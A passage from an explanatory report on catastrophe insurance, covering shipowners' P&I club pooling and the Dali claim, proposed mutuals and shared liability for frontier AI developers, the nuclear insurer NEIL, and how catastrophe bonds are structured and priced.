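| Overspill calls | 3,350 | About 9,000 | Shipowners in all 12 clubs |

Each club's share of the pool depends on the amount and type of its business, according to the London P&I Club's *Annual Report 2026* (2026). Hydra, a Bermuda reinsurer that the clubs jointly own, takes over their pool claims above $30 million. It also keeps roughly the first $104 million of each year's claims in the main part of layer 1.

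The clubs have bought reinsurance jointly since 1951 and pass the cost on to their members at rates that depend on ship type. For 2026, owners pay $1.0237 per gross ton (a measure of a ship's internal volume) for a container ship and $0.4337 for a tanker carrying refined products. The owner of a container ship of 100,000 gross tons therefore pays about $102,000 a year toward cover that reaches $3.35 billion.

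Oil pollution has a separate limit of $1 billion per claim, so an oil spill can use only a third of layer 2 and nothing above it. The clubs originally covered oil pollution without limit. After several very large spills in the 1970s and 1980s, they concluded that they could not pay if a few happened in the same year. They limited cover to $15 million per incident, then gradually raised the limit.

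Even after 170 years of claims, reinsurers also limit their cover for cyberattacks and pandemics, either of which could hit hundreds of ships at once. After an ordinary accident, the full reinsurance is available again for the next one, however many occur in a year. But above $750 million, all the malicious cyber claims in a year share a single $1.6 billion of cover, and all the pandemic claims share another $1.6 billion. The clubs pool any shortfall.

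### How overspill calls work

Any club that runs short of money can bill its own members. The London P&I Club's regulator lets it count $61.6 million of these potential bills as capital, on top of $192.4 million in reserves. When a single claim exceeds the reinsurance, every club bills its members through an overspill call.

The Swedish Club's *Rule 24 Overspill calls* explains how the clubs divide the bill. A 1976 treaty lets a shipowner limit its liability for an accident to a sum that rises with the ship's size, called the limitation fund. For any one overspill claim, the owner of each ship owes at most 2.5% of that ship's fund for property damage. In 2021 these maximums totaled about $6.3 billion across all the clubs, so the funds totaled about $252 billion ($6.3 billion ÷ 0.025). If a claim exceeded the reinsurance by $1 billion, each owner would owe about 1/252 of its ship's fund. For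 a ship with a $20 million fund, that is about $79,000. The most its owner could owe for one claim is $500,000, compared with $158 million for an American reactor owner.

The call normally goes to the owner of every ship that was in a club on the day of the accident, so an owner cannot avoid it by leaving afterward. A club can sometimes demand security for future calls. But if a member cannot pay, or another club does not pay its share, nobody has to make up the difference. The shipowner who caused the accident then recovers less from its club, and the club can delay payment while it collects. That shipowner owes whatever is still unpaid and may not have the money. The Price-Anderson Act protects victims better against this risk, because the NRC covers a reactor owner's default.

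### The Dali's bill

On March 26, 2024, the container ship *Dali* lost power and struck Baltimore's Francis Scott Key Bridge. The bridge collapsed, killing six construction workers. Federal investigators traced the blackout to one loose signal wire. The ship's insurer was Britannia, the club that shipowners founded in 1855.

The owner and the operator asked a court to limit their liability to $43.7 million, the estimated value of the damaged ship, under an 1851 American law. They settled with the federal government for $102 million. Later, before the trial, they settled with the state for $2.25 billion (Maryland Office of the Attorney General, *Attorney General Brown Announces Final Settlement with Owners and Operators*, 2026). By September 2026 the clubs had reserved just over $2.8 billion for the whole accident, according to Rosanes's *MV Dali pushes P&I market into uncharted overspill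 territory* (2026).

The reinsurance limits were slightly lower in 2024, when the International Group of P&I Clubs had $2 billion of cover above the first $100 million and $1 billion of collective overspill cover above that. A $2.8 billion claim is split across those layers as follows, in millions of dollars.

| Layer | Attachment point | Exhaustion point | Share of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britannia's retention | 0 | 10 | 10 |
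| Pool | 10 | 100 | 90 |
| Reinsurance, layers 1 to 3 | 100 | 2,100 | 2,000 |
| Collective overspill cover | 2,100 | 3,100 | 700 |
| Overspill calls | 3,100 | About 9,000 | 0 |

The clubs have not published what each club or reinsurer has paid, and some of the reserve is for unsettled claims. Britannia owed another $3.75 million within the pool layer, as well as its ordinary share of the pool, according to the broker Gallagher's *How could Baltimore bridge finances pan out*. A club with a few hundred million dollars could not have survived this claim alone, but Britannia charged its full net cost to the 2024/25 financial year and ended that year with a deficit of only $9.8 million, according to Ship Management International's *Britannia Group's 2024/25 results affected by higher-than-usual retained and Pool claims*.

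No earlier claim had reached the collective overspill cover, and one reinsurer initially declined to pay $180 million. The clubs hold $6.8 billion of reserves between them, so they were able to advance the money until the reinsurer agreed to pay. Rosanes explains that without those reserves the clubs would have had to bill their members. About $300 million of the cover remains, and Gallagher Specialty's *P&I Mid-Year Review 2026* (2026) forecasts that the claim will grow. The Group could therefore have to make its first overspill call, although it would probably be small. If the claim reached $3.5 billion, the calls would have to raise $400 million, a small fraction of what they could raise.

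The tower has so far paid what the shipowner owed, but the shipowner was not liable for all the losses. Rebuilding the bridge could cost $4.3 billion to $5.2 billion, according to the ABA Journal, so Maryland's settlement would pay for about half of it. The state considered the available insurance limits before it settled. Businesses that lost money when the port closed have done worse, because a federal judge dismissed most of the economic claims in September 2026 (Simpson, 2026, *Judge Throws Out Bulk of Economic Claims Over Baltimore Bridge Tragedy*).

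### Would the same pool work for AI developers?

The clubs' first advantage is that they insure thousands of ships whose accidents are mostly unrelated. Suppose 1,000 shipowners each have a 1% chance per year of a $100 million claim. They can expect ten claims a year, or $1 million per member. If the accidents are independent, the chance of more than 20 claims is below 0.2%, so contributions of $2 million each would be enough in almost every year. Now suppose all the ships use the same navigation software, which has a 1% chance per year of failing on every ship on the same day. The average cost is still $1 million per member, but when the software fails, every member has a $100 million claim and must contribute $100 million to the pool to cover it, which leaves them no better off than if they had no pool.

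AI users resemble the second group more than the first, because three companies supply the models behind most deployments. A pool of the developers themselves would have only a handful of members. If five of them shared a $100 billion loss equally, each would owe $20 billion. If the one that caused the accident went bankrupt, the other four would owe $25 billion each.

Long claims records help the clubs set premiums and prevent accidents. Several recent fires on container ships probably started in dangerous cargo that the shipper had not declared. In 2026 the clubs responded by requiring members' contracts to preserve the right to recover such losses from whoever is responsible. AI developers lack long claims records, and Afroze concedes that even last year's figures may be out of date.

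Even the clubs' records are little help in estimating the most extreme losses. Before the *Dali*, the largest marine insurance loss was the *Costa Concordia*, a cruise ship that ran aground in 2012 at a cost of about $1.6 billion. Reinsurers priced their cover for 2026 on the assumption that the *Dali* would cost $1.5 billion, according to Araullo, in *Baltimore bridge loss balloons to $2.8 billion as it rewrites marine record*. Almost two years after the accident, their estimate was only a little over half of today's reserve. An insurer estimating the cost of a kind of AI catastrophe that has never happened should expect to be less accurate.

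Treaties also limit what a shipowner can owe for many kinds of accident. The clubs require members to use these limits, and Gard explains that the clubs' willingness to guarantee payment to victims depends on limits that are almost impossible to break. The *Dali* is a partial exception. Its owners paid Maryland more than fifty times the limit they had asked for, but they settled before a court decided whether the limit applied, and most claims are far smaller. No treaty limits an AI developer's liability, although a legislature could, as Congress did for nuclear power.

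Afroze argues that shipping and AI are similar enough for the clubs' model to work for AI. Both can cause rare but very large losses to outsiders, through technology that its operators only partly control, and both benefit when firms work together on safety. Afroze proposes separate AI Mutual Risk Pools in finance, healthcare and human resources, with suppliers and business users of AI as members. Membership would be compulsory above a certain scale, such as 10,000 AI-made employment decisions a year. Victims would claim directly from the pool without proving fault, and the pool could then recover the money from a negligent member. Safer members would pay less. Each pool would bear the first $50 million of a claim, all the pools would share the part between $50 million and $500 million, and reinsurers would cover the rest.

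Including business users gives the pools enough members, and compulsory membership would stop careful firms from leaving as they left the old hull clubs. The design could suit harms that arise separately at each firm, such as a hiring tool that one employer set up badly. It would work much less well for a fault in a widely used model. Afroze's example of a very large loss is the faulty CrowdStrike software update of July 2024, which caused an estimated $10 billion of damage and disrupted hospitals and banks at the same time. A similar failure in an AI model would produce claims on the healthcare and finance pools on the same day, so sharing losses between them would help little.

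The proposal also leaves most of the cost of a catastrophe to reinsurers, as the shipping tower does. In shipping, the retention and the pool cover only $100 million of the *Dali*'s $2.8 billion, and reinsurers bear nearly all the rest. They accepted that risk because ships rarely have such accidents and almost never have two at once. For a $100 billion AI loss, Afroze's pools would pay at most $500 million, or 0.5%. The other $99.5 billion would have to come from a reinsurance market that already limits its cover for cyberattacks on ships to $1.6 billion a year above the lower layers.

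## A mutual for frontier AI companies, and liability shared across the industry

Afroze's pools would spread losses among the many businesses that use AI. Two other proposals would put the cost of a catastrophe on the few companies that train the most capable models. One would have those companies jointly own an insurer, and the other would legally require them to pay whatever a bankrupt competitor could not.

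### A mutual owned by the developers

Insurance can make accidents more or less likely. An insured firm has less to lose and may take less care, which economists call moral hazard. But an insurer that must pay for accidents has reason to inspect its customers and charge more for dangerous conduct. Trout (2025) compares cases of both kinds in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* and concludes that insurers are most likely to reduce harm when losses are catastrophic and fall on outsiders. Studies of pollution insurance fit this pattern. It seems that cover for small, frequent pollution sometimes made firms less careful, while cover for oil spills and leaking storage tanks made them more careful.

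Trout wants a law that makes a few frontier developers insure against a short list of catastrophes, with limits of about $2 billion or more. The policies could not exclude biological weapons, the failure of critical infrastructure, or widespread failures of AI agents. The insurer would need a strong financial rating, such as an A from AM Best. Trout thinks a broader law, requiring many firms to carry perhaps $100 million of cover for all kinds of AI harm, would achieve much less. In Trout's view, insurers would sell those policies but exclude catastrophes if they could, and none would set up an institution to study catastrophes.

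*Reinsuring AI* (2025) instead proposes an industry pool for smaller, recurring losses and federally backed reinsurance for extreme ones. By Trout's reasoning, the developers' shared money would not cover the losses they have the weakest incentives to prevent.

After talking to insurers, Trout expects that a few would sell up to a few hundred million dollars of cover, at a premium of 6% to 10% of the limit. Probably none would sell much more than $500 million. Trout does not want the insurance requirement to stop AI development, so the government would encourage developers to form a mutual. If they failed to agree, the government could force insurers into a joint underwriting association, a pool that would have to offer the cover. The mutual should be cheaper because it would return any surplus to its members.

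Developers could not satisfy the law with a pure captive, an insurer that covers only the company that owns it. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for other risks, and OpenAI has discussed setting one up, according to the press report *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*. A premium paid to a captive stays within the corporate group, and the captive has little reason to challenge its parent. Trout also fears that the richest developers would insure themselves and leave smaller ones unable to find cover. Members of a mutual can lose money from each other's accidents, so they have a reason to object when one of them is careless.

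Trout argued for a mutual again in September 2026, in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, 2026). Kvist and Dattani are co-founders of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which employs Trout. AIUC develops standards, audits and risk models for AI insurance, all of which a mutual would need, so the three could gain from their proposal. VentureBeat lists Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, among AIUC's investors. AIUC did not fund Trout's 2025 paper, and Trout says in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) that the research behind it was done before Trout joined the company.

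### How the mutual would enforce standards

Trout, Kvist and Dattani argue that courts are too slow and poorly equipped to manage frontier AI. Most lawsuits end in a settlement drafted by lawyers, and no technical expert finds out what went wrong. They want the mutual to enforce safety standards, organise peer review of incidents and pool money for safety research. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a self-regulatory body for the industry, and Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk called the idea thoughtful. A mutual would have a stronger reason than such a body to enforce its rules, because its members would pay when the rules failed.

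The mutual's strongest power would be to refuse cover. If a developer could not legally operate without insurance and only the mutual sold it, a refusal would shut the developer down. The mutual could also attach conditions to a policy. Cyber insurers already make some customers use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Trout suggests that AI insurers could require protection against prompt injection, in which instructions in the text a model reads hijack the model. An insurer can impose such a condition without knowing exactly how much it reduces the chance of a catastrophe.

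Trout and colleagues want insurers to require a structured report before they settle a major claim. As in aviation, investigators would examine the company's decisions as well as the technical fault, including whether managers ignored warnings from tests before release. Such a report could help victims prove negligence in court. In cyber insurance, this legal risk has led companies to prefer lawyers to safety engineers and to hide what investigators find. Trout and colleagues therefore want governments to change liability and disclosure rules so that companies can learn from incidents.

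A single insurer for the whole industry would have more reason to pay for research. An insurer with competitors can spend money making a developer safer and then lose that customer to a cheaper rival. But Trout points out that a monopoly could also hold safety back. In negligence cases, courts in practice compare a firm's conduct with industry practice. An insurer that covered the whole industry could keep claims down by keeping that standard low, and research that revealed a better safeguard would raise it for every member. Trout's answer is strict liability, under which following industry practice is no defence. The proposal therefore works best with strict liability, which does not yet exist for AI.

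### The nuclear industry's own mutual

The main precedent is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual that insures American nuclear plants against damage and the cost of decontamination. Its members are the companies that own or run the plants. For the policy year starting in October 2006, the South Texas Project paid a premium of $1.963 million for $500 million of property cover, and NEIL could bill it for another ten times that premium, or $19.63 million (NEIL, 2006). By 2014, the premium had risen to $4.785 million and the possible additional bill to $47.85 million (NEIL, *Primary Property and Decontamination Liability Insurance Policy*, 2014).

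Captive International (2016) reported that NEIL had never used its right to bill members. NEIL aims to hold enough to pay two claims at the full policy limit. Weiss Ratings' *Nuclear Electric Ins Ltd* puts its capital at $4.0 billion and its premiums at about $400 million a year. If members can be billed up to ten times all of those premiums, NEIL could bill them for roughly another $4 billion.

The evidence that NEIL has made reactors safer is thinner. According to InsuranceNewsNet, AM Best describes a loss-prevention department at NEIL that works with members and draws on a panel of nuclear engineers. Trout and colleagues call NEIL critical to the industry's self-regulation, but give no figures for accidents prevented. As with the liability insurers' inspections, it is hard to separate NEIL's effect on safety from the NRC's.

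American Nuclear Insurers, which ordinary insurers own, also bases premiums partly on its engineers' inspections, so nuclear power doesn't show that member ownership makes an insurer diligent either. Its focus on one industry or its lack of competitors could explain its diligence. Trout has wider evidence for mutuals, since they account for nearly all the best-known cases of insurers acting as regulators.

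NEIL also has an easier job than an AI mutual would. It covers damage to its members' own reactors, which are worth billions of dollars, so the members want to protect them. An AI catastrophe would mostly hurt people outside the company. The shipowners' clubs are a closer match because these mutuals cover harm to others.

### Friedman's shared residual liability

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes a legal rule for catastrophes whose damages exceed what the responsible frontier developer can pay. The other frontier developers would have to cover the rest. Friedman, a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, takes the idea from US state guaranty funds. When an insurer fails, the other insurers in the state pay into a fund that covers its customers' claims.

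Each developer's share would depend on how risky it was. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American bank deposits, already charges banks using formulas that combine financial and risk measures. Friedman suggests a formula based on a developer's computing power, the number of parameters in its models (the values that training adjusts) and its revenue from AI products.

Friedman does not give the inputs weights, so this invented example uses a simple average. Developer E causes $100 billion of harm and can pay only $20 billion, so four other developers must cover the remaining $80 billion. The portion each one pays is the average of its share of the four developers' computing power and its share of their AI revenue.

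| Developer | Share of computing power | Share of AI revenue | Average | Bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 50% | 45% | $36 billion |
| B | 30% | 30% | 30% | $24 billion |
| C | 20% | 10% | 15% | $12 billion |
| D | 10% | 10% | 10% | $8 billion |

If A had spent heavily on testing and halved its own chance of a disaster, its bill would still be $36 billion. If it had instead halved its computing power and kept its revenue, its average would fall to 37.5% and its bill to $30 billion. With these inputs, a smaller developer pays less, whether or not it is more careful. Charging by size could still be useful. Trout argues that even crude measures of risk can discourage firms from building and deploying too much, which competition may be pushing them to do.

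Parameter count is a weaker input. Friedman warns that a regulation covering only models above a fixed number of parameters could soon miss smaller models with dangerous abilities. A formula that uses parameter counts would undercharge the developers of those smaller models.

Friedman mainly hopes that developers would start to monitor one another. Suppose E has a 1% chance each year of causing this catastrophe. The other four then face an expected cost of $800 million a year, of which A's share is $360 million. If a thorough audit halved E's risk, the four would save $400 million a year between them. But if the audit cost $200 million a year, each developer would prefer that another one paid for it, since even A would save only $180 million.

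A mutual could solve this by splitting the cost of one audit among all four. If A paid 45%, it would spend $90 million to save $180 million. Friedman expects shared liability to lead developers to form mutuals, perhaps with more cover for members that adopt stricter safety practices. The developers might also agree to outside audits and share alignment tools, which detect or prevent dangerous behaviour in models.

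Shared liability could weaken E's caution if E expected its competitors to pay. Friedman's simplest remedy is for competitors to pay nothing until E has run out of money. There might be reason to step in sooner if E were close to an important safety discovery, or if its bankruptcy could put its staff and technology in the hands of a less scrupulous company. Friedman would allow an earlier trigger, such as a fixed sum or a decision by a public authority. E might then have to repay the help as a loan and lose access to government grants.

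If the others pay only after E is ruined, E can still lose no more than its $20 billion. E therefore has no direct legal reason to take more care, and any extra pressure has to come from its competitors. Friedman argues that they will press E harder if they suspect it is becoming reckless. They would certainly want to, but shared liability alone does not entitle them to inspect E's models or delay a release. A mutual could do both through the terms of its policies, especially if cover were compulsory.

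A mutual and shared liability can work together. Friedman says that insurance would simply raise the loss at which shared liability begins. Trout and colleagues also list residual liability alongside the mutual as a way to compensate victims and give the industry more reason to police itself.

### Few members and shared faults

A mutual with five members cannot rely on premiums as a large insurer can. Suppose each member has a $2 billion policy and a 1% chance per year of a full claim. If each member paid only the average cost of $20 million a year, the mutual would take 20 years to collect enough for one claim, and the chance of at least one claim in that time is 63%. A right like NEIL's to bill members for ten times their premiums would raise only $1 billion. The members would have to put in capital at the start, pay much higher premiums or accept larger bills. Annual premiums of 6% to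 10% of the limit, which Trout expects for smaller policies, would raise $2 billion in about two to three years.

Trout and colleagues accept that there are few possible customers and that outside insurers would not supply most of the money. They would rely more on preventing losses, which is easier with few members. Insurers told Trout that they give disproportionate attention to policies with limits above roughly $100 million. A mutual with five very large policies could study each developer closely.

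Common causes of failure are a harder problem, as they would be for a shipping pool whose members all used the same navigation software. The mutual might create this problem itself, because its standards would encourage members to adopt the same safeguards. Suppose a shared monitoring tool cut the yearly risk of a claim from each of five developers from 1% to 0.5%, but any failure of the tool led to claims from all five at once. The mutual should probably still require the tool, since the average loss would halve and fewer people would be hurt on average, but it would need far more money to survive the worst year.

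Trout and colleagues expect an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island to hurt all frontier developers, including those not involved. This shared risk gives them a reason to police one another, but the damage from such an accident would make the mutual's bills harder to pay.

### Trade secrets and antitrust law

To judge whether a developer is safe, the mutual would need to see how it trains, tests and protects its models. These are some of the things a developer least wants its competitors to know. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that even an investigation after an incident could require access to the model, which would raise trade-secret and security concerns.

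Trout's plan for staffing the mutual makes this worse. Insurers lack expertise in frontier AI, so developers could lend the mutual their engineers, as nuclear companies have done in similar programmes. An engineer who spent six months examining a competitor's model would then return to work on their own company's model. Permanent staff, like the engineers at American Nuclear Insurers, would be safer. They could send members a score or a list of required repairs without revealing how the model works. Similarly, Trout and colleagues suggest that governments could give insurers summary scores from classified tests. Friedman's plan is more exposed to the problem if developers monitor one another directly.

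Antitrust law limits agreements between competitors. Under the rule of reason, American courts weigh an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably pass, but suggests writing an explicit exemption into the law to remove doubt. In September 2026, OpenAI was already working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind to address AI safety problems, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

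A mutual that sold compulsory cover would have much more power than an informal group. Its members could use strict standards or high premiums to keep a new competitor out, and a broad exemption would protect them if they did. Limiting the exemption to safety work and having a public authority hear appeals from developers refused cover would reduce this danger. The joint underwriting association has an advantage here because insurers, which do not sell AI models, would control it.

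The members might also hold one another to weak safety standards. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, objects to proposals that let developers choose their own safety auditors, because an auditor that wants the work has a conflict of interest. Weil would require liability insurance instead, so that insurers risk their own capital on their judgments. In a mutual, much of that capital belongs to the developers. They would lose money if a dangerous member caused an accident, but they could all save money now by agreeing on standards that are cheap to meet, and they might all underestimate the same danger. Trout's requirement for a high financial rating would add an outside check on whether premiums and reserves were too low, but it would help only if the rating agency could judge the risk itself.

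### Reckless members and developers outside the pool

Careful firms may stay out of a pool if they expect to pay for reckless ones, just as careful shipowners left the old hull clubs. Trout and Friedman would both compel firms to stay, which would keep the pool together but not make the sharing fair. Trout concedes that insurers may struggle to price differences in technological risk between developers, so premiums would depend heavily on size and on where companies use a developer's models. A careful developer could then pay as much as a careless one of the same size.

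Strict conditions on cover would protect careful members better than Friedman's proposal to treat payments as loans, because a reckless developer would have to improve or lose its policy. Loans would help only if the failed developer later earned enough to repay them. Large American law firms have at least shown that direct competitors can share liability, since many formed mutuals even though they could buy commercial insurance.

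Developers outside the pool could undercut its members. If the annual premium were 6% to 10% of the limit, a $2 billion policy would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, which a leading developer could afford but a new one might not. Trout would apply the requirement only to the few companies at the frontier, and suggests that if smaller ones had to join, their required cover could rise with their activity. But smaller developers may later build models as dangerous as today's frontier models, so the list of members would need regular revision.

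Open-weight developers, which publish their models' parameters for anyone to download, fit the scheme especially badly. Once people have copies, they can remove the safeguards, and the mutual cannot make the developer withdraw or repair the model. The developer may not know how much people use the model, so cover could not easily rise with use. A developer that gave its model away might also owe little under Friedman's formula, because it would have little AI revenue.

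Insurance requirements are hard to enforce against foreign developers. Ports can turn away an uninsured tanker, but people can download a model from a country that doesn't require developers to carry insurance. If the pool had to pay for a catastrophe that such a developer caused, its members would be covering a company they had never been able to inspect. Otherwise, the victims could collect only from the developer, if they could reach its assets at all.

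## Hurricane and earthquake bonds: how catastrophe bonds work and are priced

Investors in a catastrophe bond put up their money before a disaster, whereas reactor owners, shipowners and members of mutual insurers promise to pay after one. Most of the bond's investors have no other connection with the industry it protects.

Insurers turned to such investors after Hurricane Andrew hit Florida and the Gulf Coast in 1992. According to the Chicago Fed's *Catastrophe Bonds* (2018), the storm caused $27 billion of damage, of which insurance covered $15.5 billion, and eight insurers failed. The reinsurance executive Dirk Lohmann recalled in Financial History (2016) that many insurers had not been using simulation models to estimate their possible hurricane losses, although such models were already on sale. After Andrew, insurers wanted more reinsurance along the coast than reinsurers would sell.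 They issued the first catastrophe bonds in 1997, and the Wharton Risk Center's *Cat Bond Primer* (2021) traces the growth of these securities to the shortage of reinsurance.

### One bond from sale to repayment

In spring 2026 the property insurer Florida Peninsula wanted three years of hurricane cover starting on June 1, and it bought part of it through a bond called Palm Re 2026-1. The trade publication Artemis reported the final terms in *Florida Peninsula secures upsized $250m Palm Re 2026-1 cat bond*.

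Florida Peninsula is the bond's sponsor, the party that buys the protection. A separate Bermuda company, Palm Re Ltd., sells the bond and holds the investors' money. This kind of company is called a special purpose vehicle, and its separation from the sponsor keeps the money away from the sponsor's other creditors.

Investors paid $250 million for the bond. In a typical deal, the vehicle puts this principal into a collateral account that holds funds invested in US Treasury securities. Florida Peninsula pays 5% of the principal each year, or $12.5 million, and the vehicle passes this on to the investors along with the collateral's earnings. Such collateral was earning 3.70% in late May. At that rate, it would add $9.25 million a year, bringing the total coupon to $21.75 million, or 8.7% of the principal.

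If no hurricane costs Florida Peninsula enough to trigger the bond during the three years, investors get their $250 million back. When the sale began, the bond was to cover a share of the insurer's losses between $970 million and $1.42 billion from any one storm, according to Artemis. The sponsor later raised the bond's size from $150 million, but the expected loss stayed the same, so the layer probably did too. The layer is $450 million wide and the bond holds $250 million, so for a loss of L million dollars the bond pays

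(250 ÷ 450) × min(450, max(0, L − 970)).

A storm that cost the insurer $1.2 billion would reach $230 million into the layer. Palm Re would pay Florida Peninsula about $128 million from the collateral, and investors would eventually get back the other $122 million. If the storm cost the insurer $1.42 billion or more, investors would lose all their principal.

### Why the collateral matters

Because the principal is already in the account, Florida Peninsula does not have to rely on its investors being able to pay after a hurricane. This arrangement is expensive because every dollar of cover needs a dollar of collateral. A reinsurer, by contrast, can promise more in total than it holds, since its customers in Florida and Japan are unlikely to suffer disasters in the same year.

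The cover also depends on the collateral keeping its value. In many early deals, the vehicle bought riskier assets than Treasury securities, and a bank agreed through a swap to make up any fall in their value. Lehman Brothers was the bank in some major deals when it collapsed in September 2008. Suppose a vehicle's assets had fallen in value from $100 million to $70 million. With the bank bankrupt, investors stood to lose $30 million even if no hurricane came, and the sponsor could be $30 million short if one did.

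The Chicago Fed found that catastrophe bonds with Lehman as counterparty collapsed in price during the financial crisis, while the prices of other catastrophe bonds barely moved. Nobody issued a new catastrophe bond until early 2009. Treasury money market funds then became the normal collateral, and by the last quarter of that year investors were willing to buy $1.6 billion of new bonds.

### Triggers and basis risk

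Palm Re has an indemnity trigger, so its payout depends on the sponsor's actual losses. Payouts on other bonds depend on losses across the insurance industry, a model's estimate of the sponsor's losses, or, for a parametric trigger, a physical measurement such as wind speed.

In an invented example, an insurer with 5% of the market wants $100 million of cover for hurricane losses between $500 million and $600 million. If a hurricane then costs the insurer $600 million, the payout depends on the trigger it chose.

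| Trigger | The bond starts to pay at | It pays in full at | Result after the storm | Payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual loss | $500 million of the insurer's claims | $600 million | $600 million | $100 million |
| Industry loss | $10 billion of all insurers' claims | $12 billion | $9 billion | $0 |
| Modelled loss | $500 million of estimated claims | $600 million | $560 million | $60 million |
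| Physical measurement | 130 mph at a chosen weather station | 130 mph | 126 mph | $0 |

The industry-loss bond fails because the storm struck where the insurer had more than its usual 5% of customers. For the modelled-loss bond, a specialist firm enters the storm's path and wind speeds into a model containing the insurer's list of buildings, and in this case the model underestimates the damage. Both are examples of basis risk, the chance that a payout does not match the actual loss. Basis risk can also favour the sponsor, since a 131 mph gust at the station would release the full $100 million even if the storm damaged few of the houses the insurer covers.

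Sponsors accept basis risk to get their money sooner. An indemnity bond cannot pay until adjusters have settled or estimated thousands of claims, which the Chicago Fed calculates takes two to three years on average. Bonds with industry-loss or parametric triggers take about three months. Governments that need cash for food and shelter therefore tend to choose parametric triggers. A Caribbean insurance pool that has used parametric bonds paid Haiti just over $20 million within 14 days of Hurricane Matthew in 2016.

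Most insurers prefer a payout that matches their losses. Indemnity bonds made up 49% of issuance from 1997 to 2017, but 81% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Artemis' *Q2 2026 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report* (2026). Industry-loss bonds made up 15% that quarter and parametric bonds just over 3%, and the report's breakdown includes no modelled-loss bonds. Investors in an indemnity bond have to trust the sponsor to choose its customers carefully and not to overpay claims, because they can lose their principal if the sponsor does either badly.

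An outside estimate avoids that problem, but the payout can then depend on how the estimator classifies a storm. In 2010 the insurer American Family sponsored Mariah Re, a $100 million bond that would start to pay when thunderstorms and tornadoes had cost the industry $825 million, as estimated by the modelling firm AIR Worldwide. After the tornadoes of spring 2011, AIR's estimate reached $836.6 million, which would have cost investors $11.6 million. In November AIR reclassified one Kansas storm from "non-metro" to "metro", and its formula gave metropolitan losses more weight. That change alone raised the estimate to $954.6 million, and investors lost the entire $100 million, $88.4 million more than under the earlier estimate.

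### Where the expected loss comes from

According to the published terms, a hurricane has a 1.57% chance of triggering Palm Re each year, or about once in 64 years. The expected loss, which is the average yearly loss as a share of the principal, is 1.37%. It is lower than the chance of a trigger because in some of those hurricanes investors would lose only part of the principal.

Modelling firms estimate these figures with simulations because past claims are not enough. Systematic records of Atlantic hurricanes go back to 1851, so they would contain only two or three losses as rare as this one, and most of the houses that Florida Peninsula insures today did not exist then. The firms use the records to learn how often storms form, where they travel and how strong they become, then simulate thousands of possible hurricane seasons. For each storm, the model calculates the wind at every insured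 building, the likely damage, and the insurer's share of the repair bill.

If a firm simulated 10,000 years for Palm Re, the sponsor's losses would reach the layer in about 157 of them. Payouts over the 10,000 years would total about 137 times the bond's principal, an average of 1.37% of principal a year. The simulation can produce storms nobody has seen, but it relies on physical processes that scientists have measured many times in smaller storms.

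Firms use the same method for the whole world. Verisk's *2026 Global Modeled Catastrophe Losses Report* (2026) estimates that natural disasters cost property insurers an average of $171 billion a year. Verisk says the 2025 losses, including those from the Los Angeles wildfires, fell within the range its models had produced. This offers some reassurance, but Verisk sells the models, and one year's losses can easily fall within a wide range. Even a few years of results can hardly show whether a 1.37% estimate should have been 1% or 2%.

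### The price and the risk multiple

A catastrophe bond's yield is the return on its collateral plus a spread, the extra amount that the sponsor pays investors for taking the risk. Dividing the spread by the expected loss gives the risk multiple. For Palm Re, the calculation is

5% ÷ 1.37% = 3.65.

Florida Peninsula pays $3.65 for each dollar it can expect to recover. Investors can expect to earn 3.70% + 5% − 1.37% = 7.33% a year after expected losses. In most years they will earn 8.7%, but in a bad year they could lose everything they invested.

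Palm Re was more expensive than average for its risk. Across all outstanding bonds in late May, the spread was 5.72% and the expected loss was 2.39%, a multiple of 2.4, according to figures from the fund manager Plenum in Artemis' *Cat bond market yield rises to 9.42% in May* (2026). The average multiple on newly issued bonds has changed greatly since 2023.

| Year | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Fourth quarter |
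|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5.52 | 4.82 | 6.87 | 3.68 |
| 2025 | 3.54 | 3.14 | 2.84 | 2.44 |
| 2026 | 2.61 | 2.29 | | |

The average multiple for 2023 was 4.54, the highest in more than 20 years, according to Artemis' *Cat bond investors secured higher risk-adjusted returns in 2023 as multiple rises* (2024). Artemis' *Q4 2025 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report* (2026) shows the decline through 2025. These averages weight small and large bonds equally, and they depend on which risks sponsors sell in a given quarter. Even so, prices clearly rose and then fell. The multiple was 2.23 in the second quarter of 2021, before the rise, and almost the same in 2026.

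The multiple already accounts for the modelled risk, so a higher chance of hurricanes cannot explain the rise. After Hurricane Ian hit Florida in September 2022, investors demanded much higher returns to hold the same risk. Those returns attracted new money, which pushed prices down again. The average spread fell from about 11% in early 2023 to 5.2% in February 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Catastrophe-Bond Risk Premia Drop to Rates Last Seen in 2022* (2026). The consultancy Lane Financial counts two earlier periods of low prices, each lasting about four years, and finds that periods of high prices usually last two or three. It expected a total return of only about 6% for 2026, according to Artemis' *Catastrophe bond market expected total return just 6% for 2026* (2026).

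The spread alone is therefore a poor measure of risk. A 6% spread would imply an expected loss of 2.7% at the 2021 multiple of 2.23, but 1.2% at the 2023 multiple of 4.82. Investors in hurricane bonds can tell these cases apart because a modelling firm gives them an estimate of the expected loss before they name a price.

### Why investors demand more than the expected loss

Florida Citizens, the state's insurer of last resort, sold a bond in May 2026 with three classes of notes that cover successive layers of its hurricane losses. Class C loses money first, then B, then A. Artemis published the expected losses and the spreads first offered to investors, and the table uses the middle of each range. At least some of the notes had a lower final spread.

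| Notes | Expected loss | Spread first offered | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class C | 2.41% | 9.00% | 3.7 |
| Class B | 1.74% | 7.25% | 4.2 |
| Class A | 1.35% | 6.25% | 4.6 |

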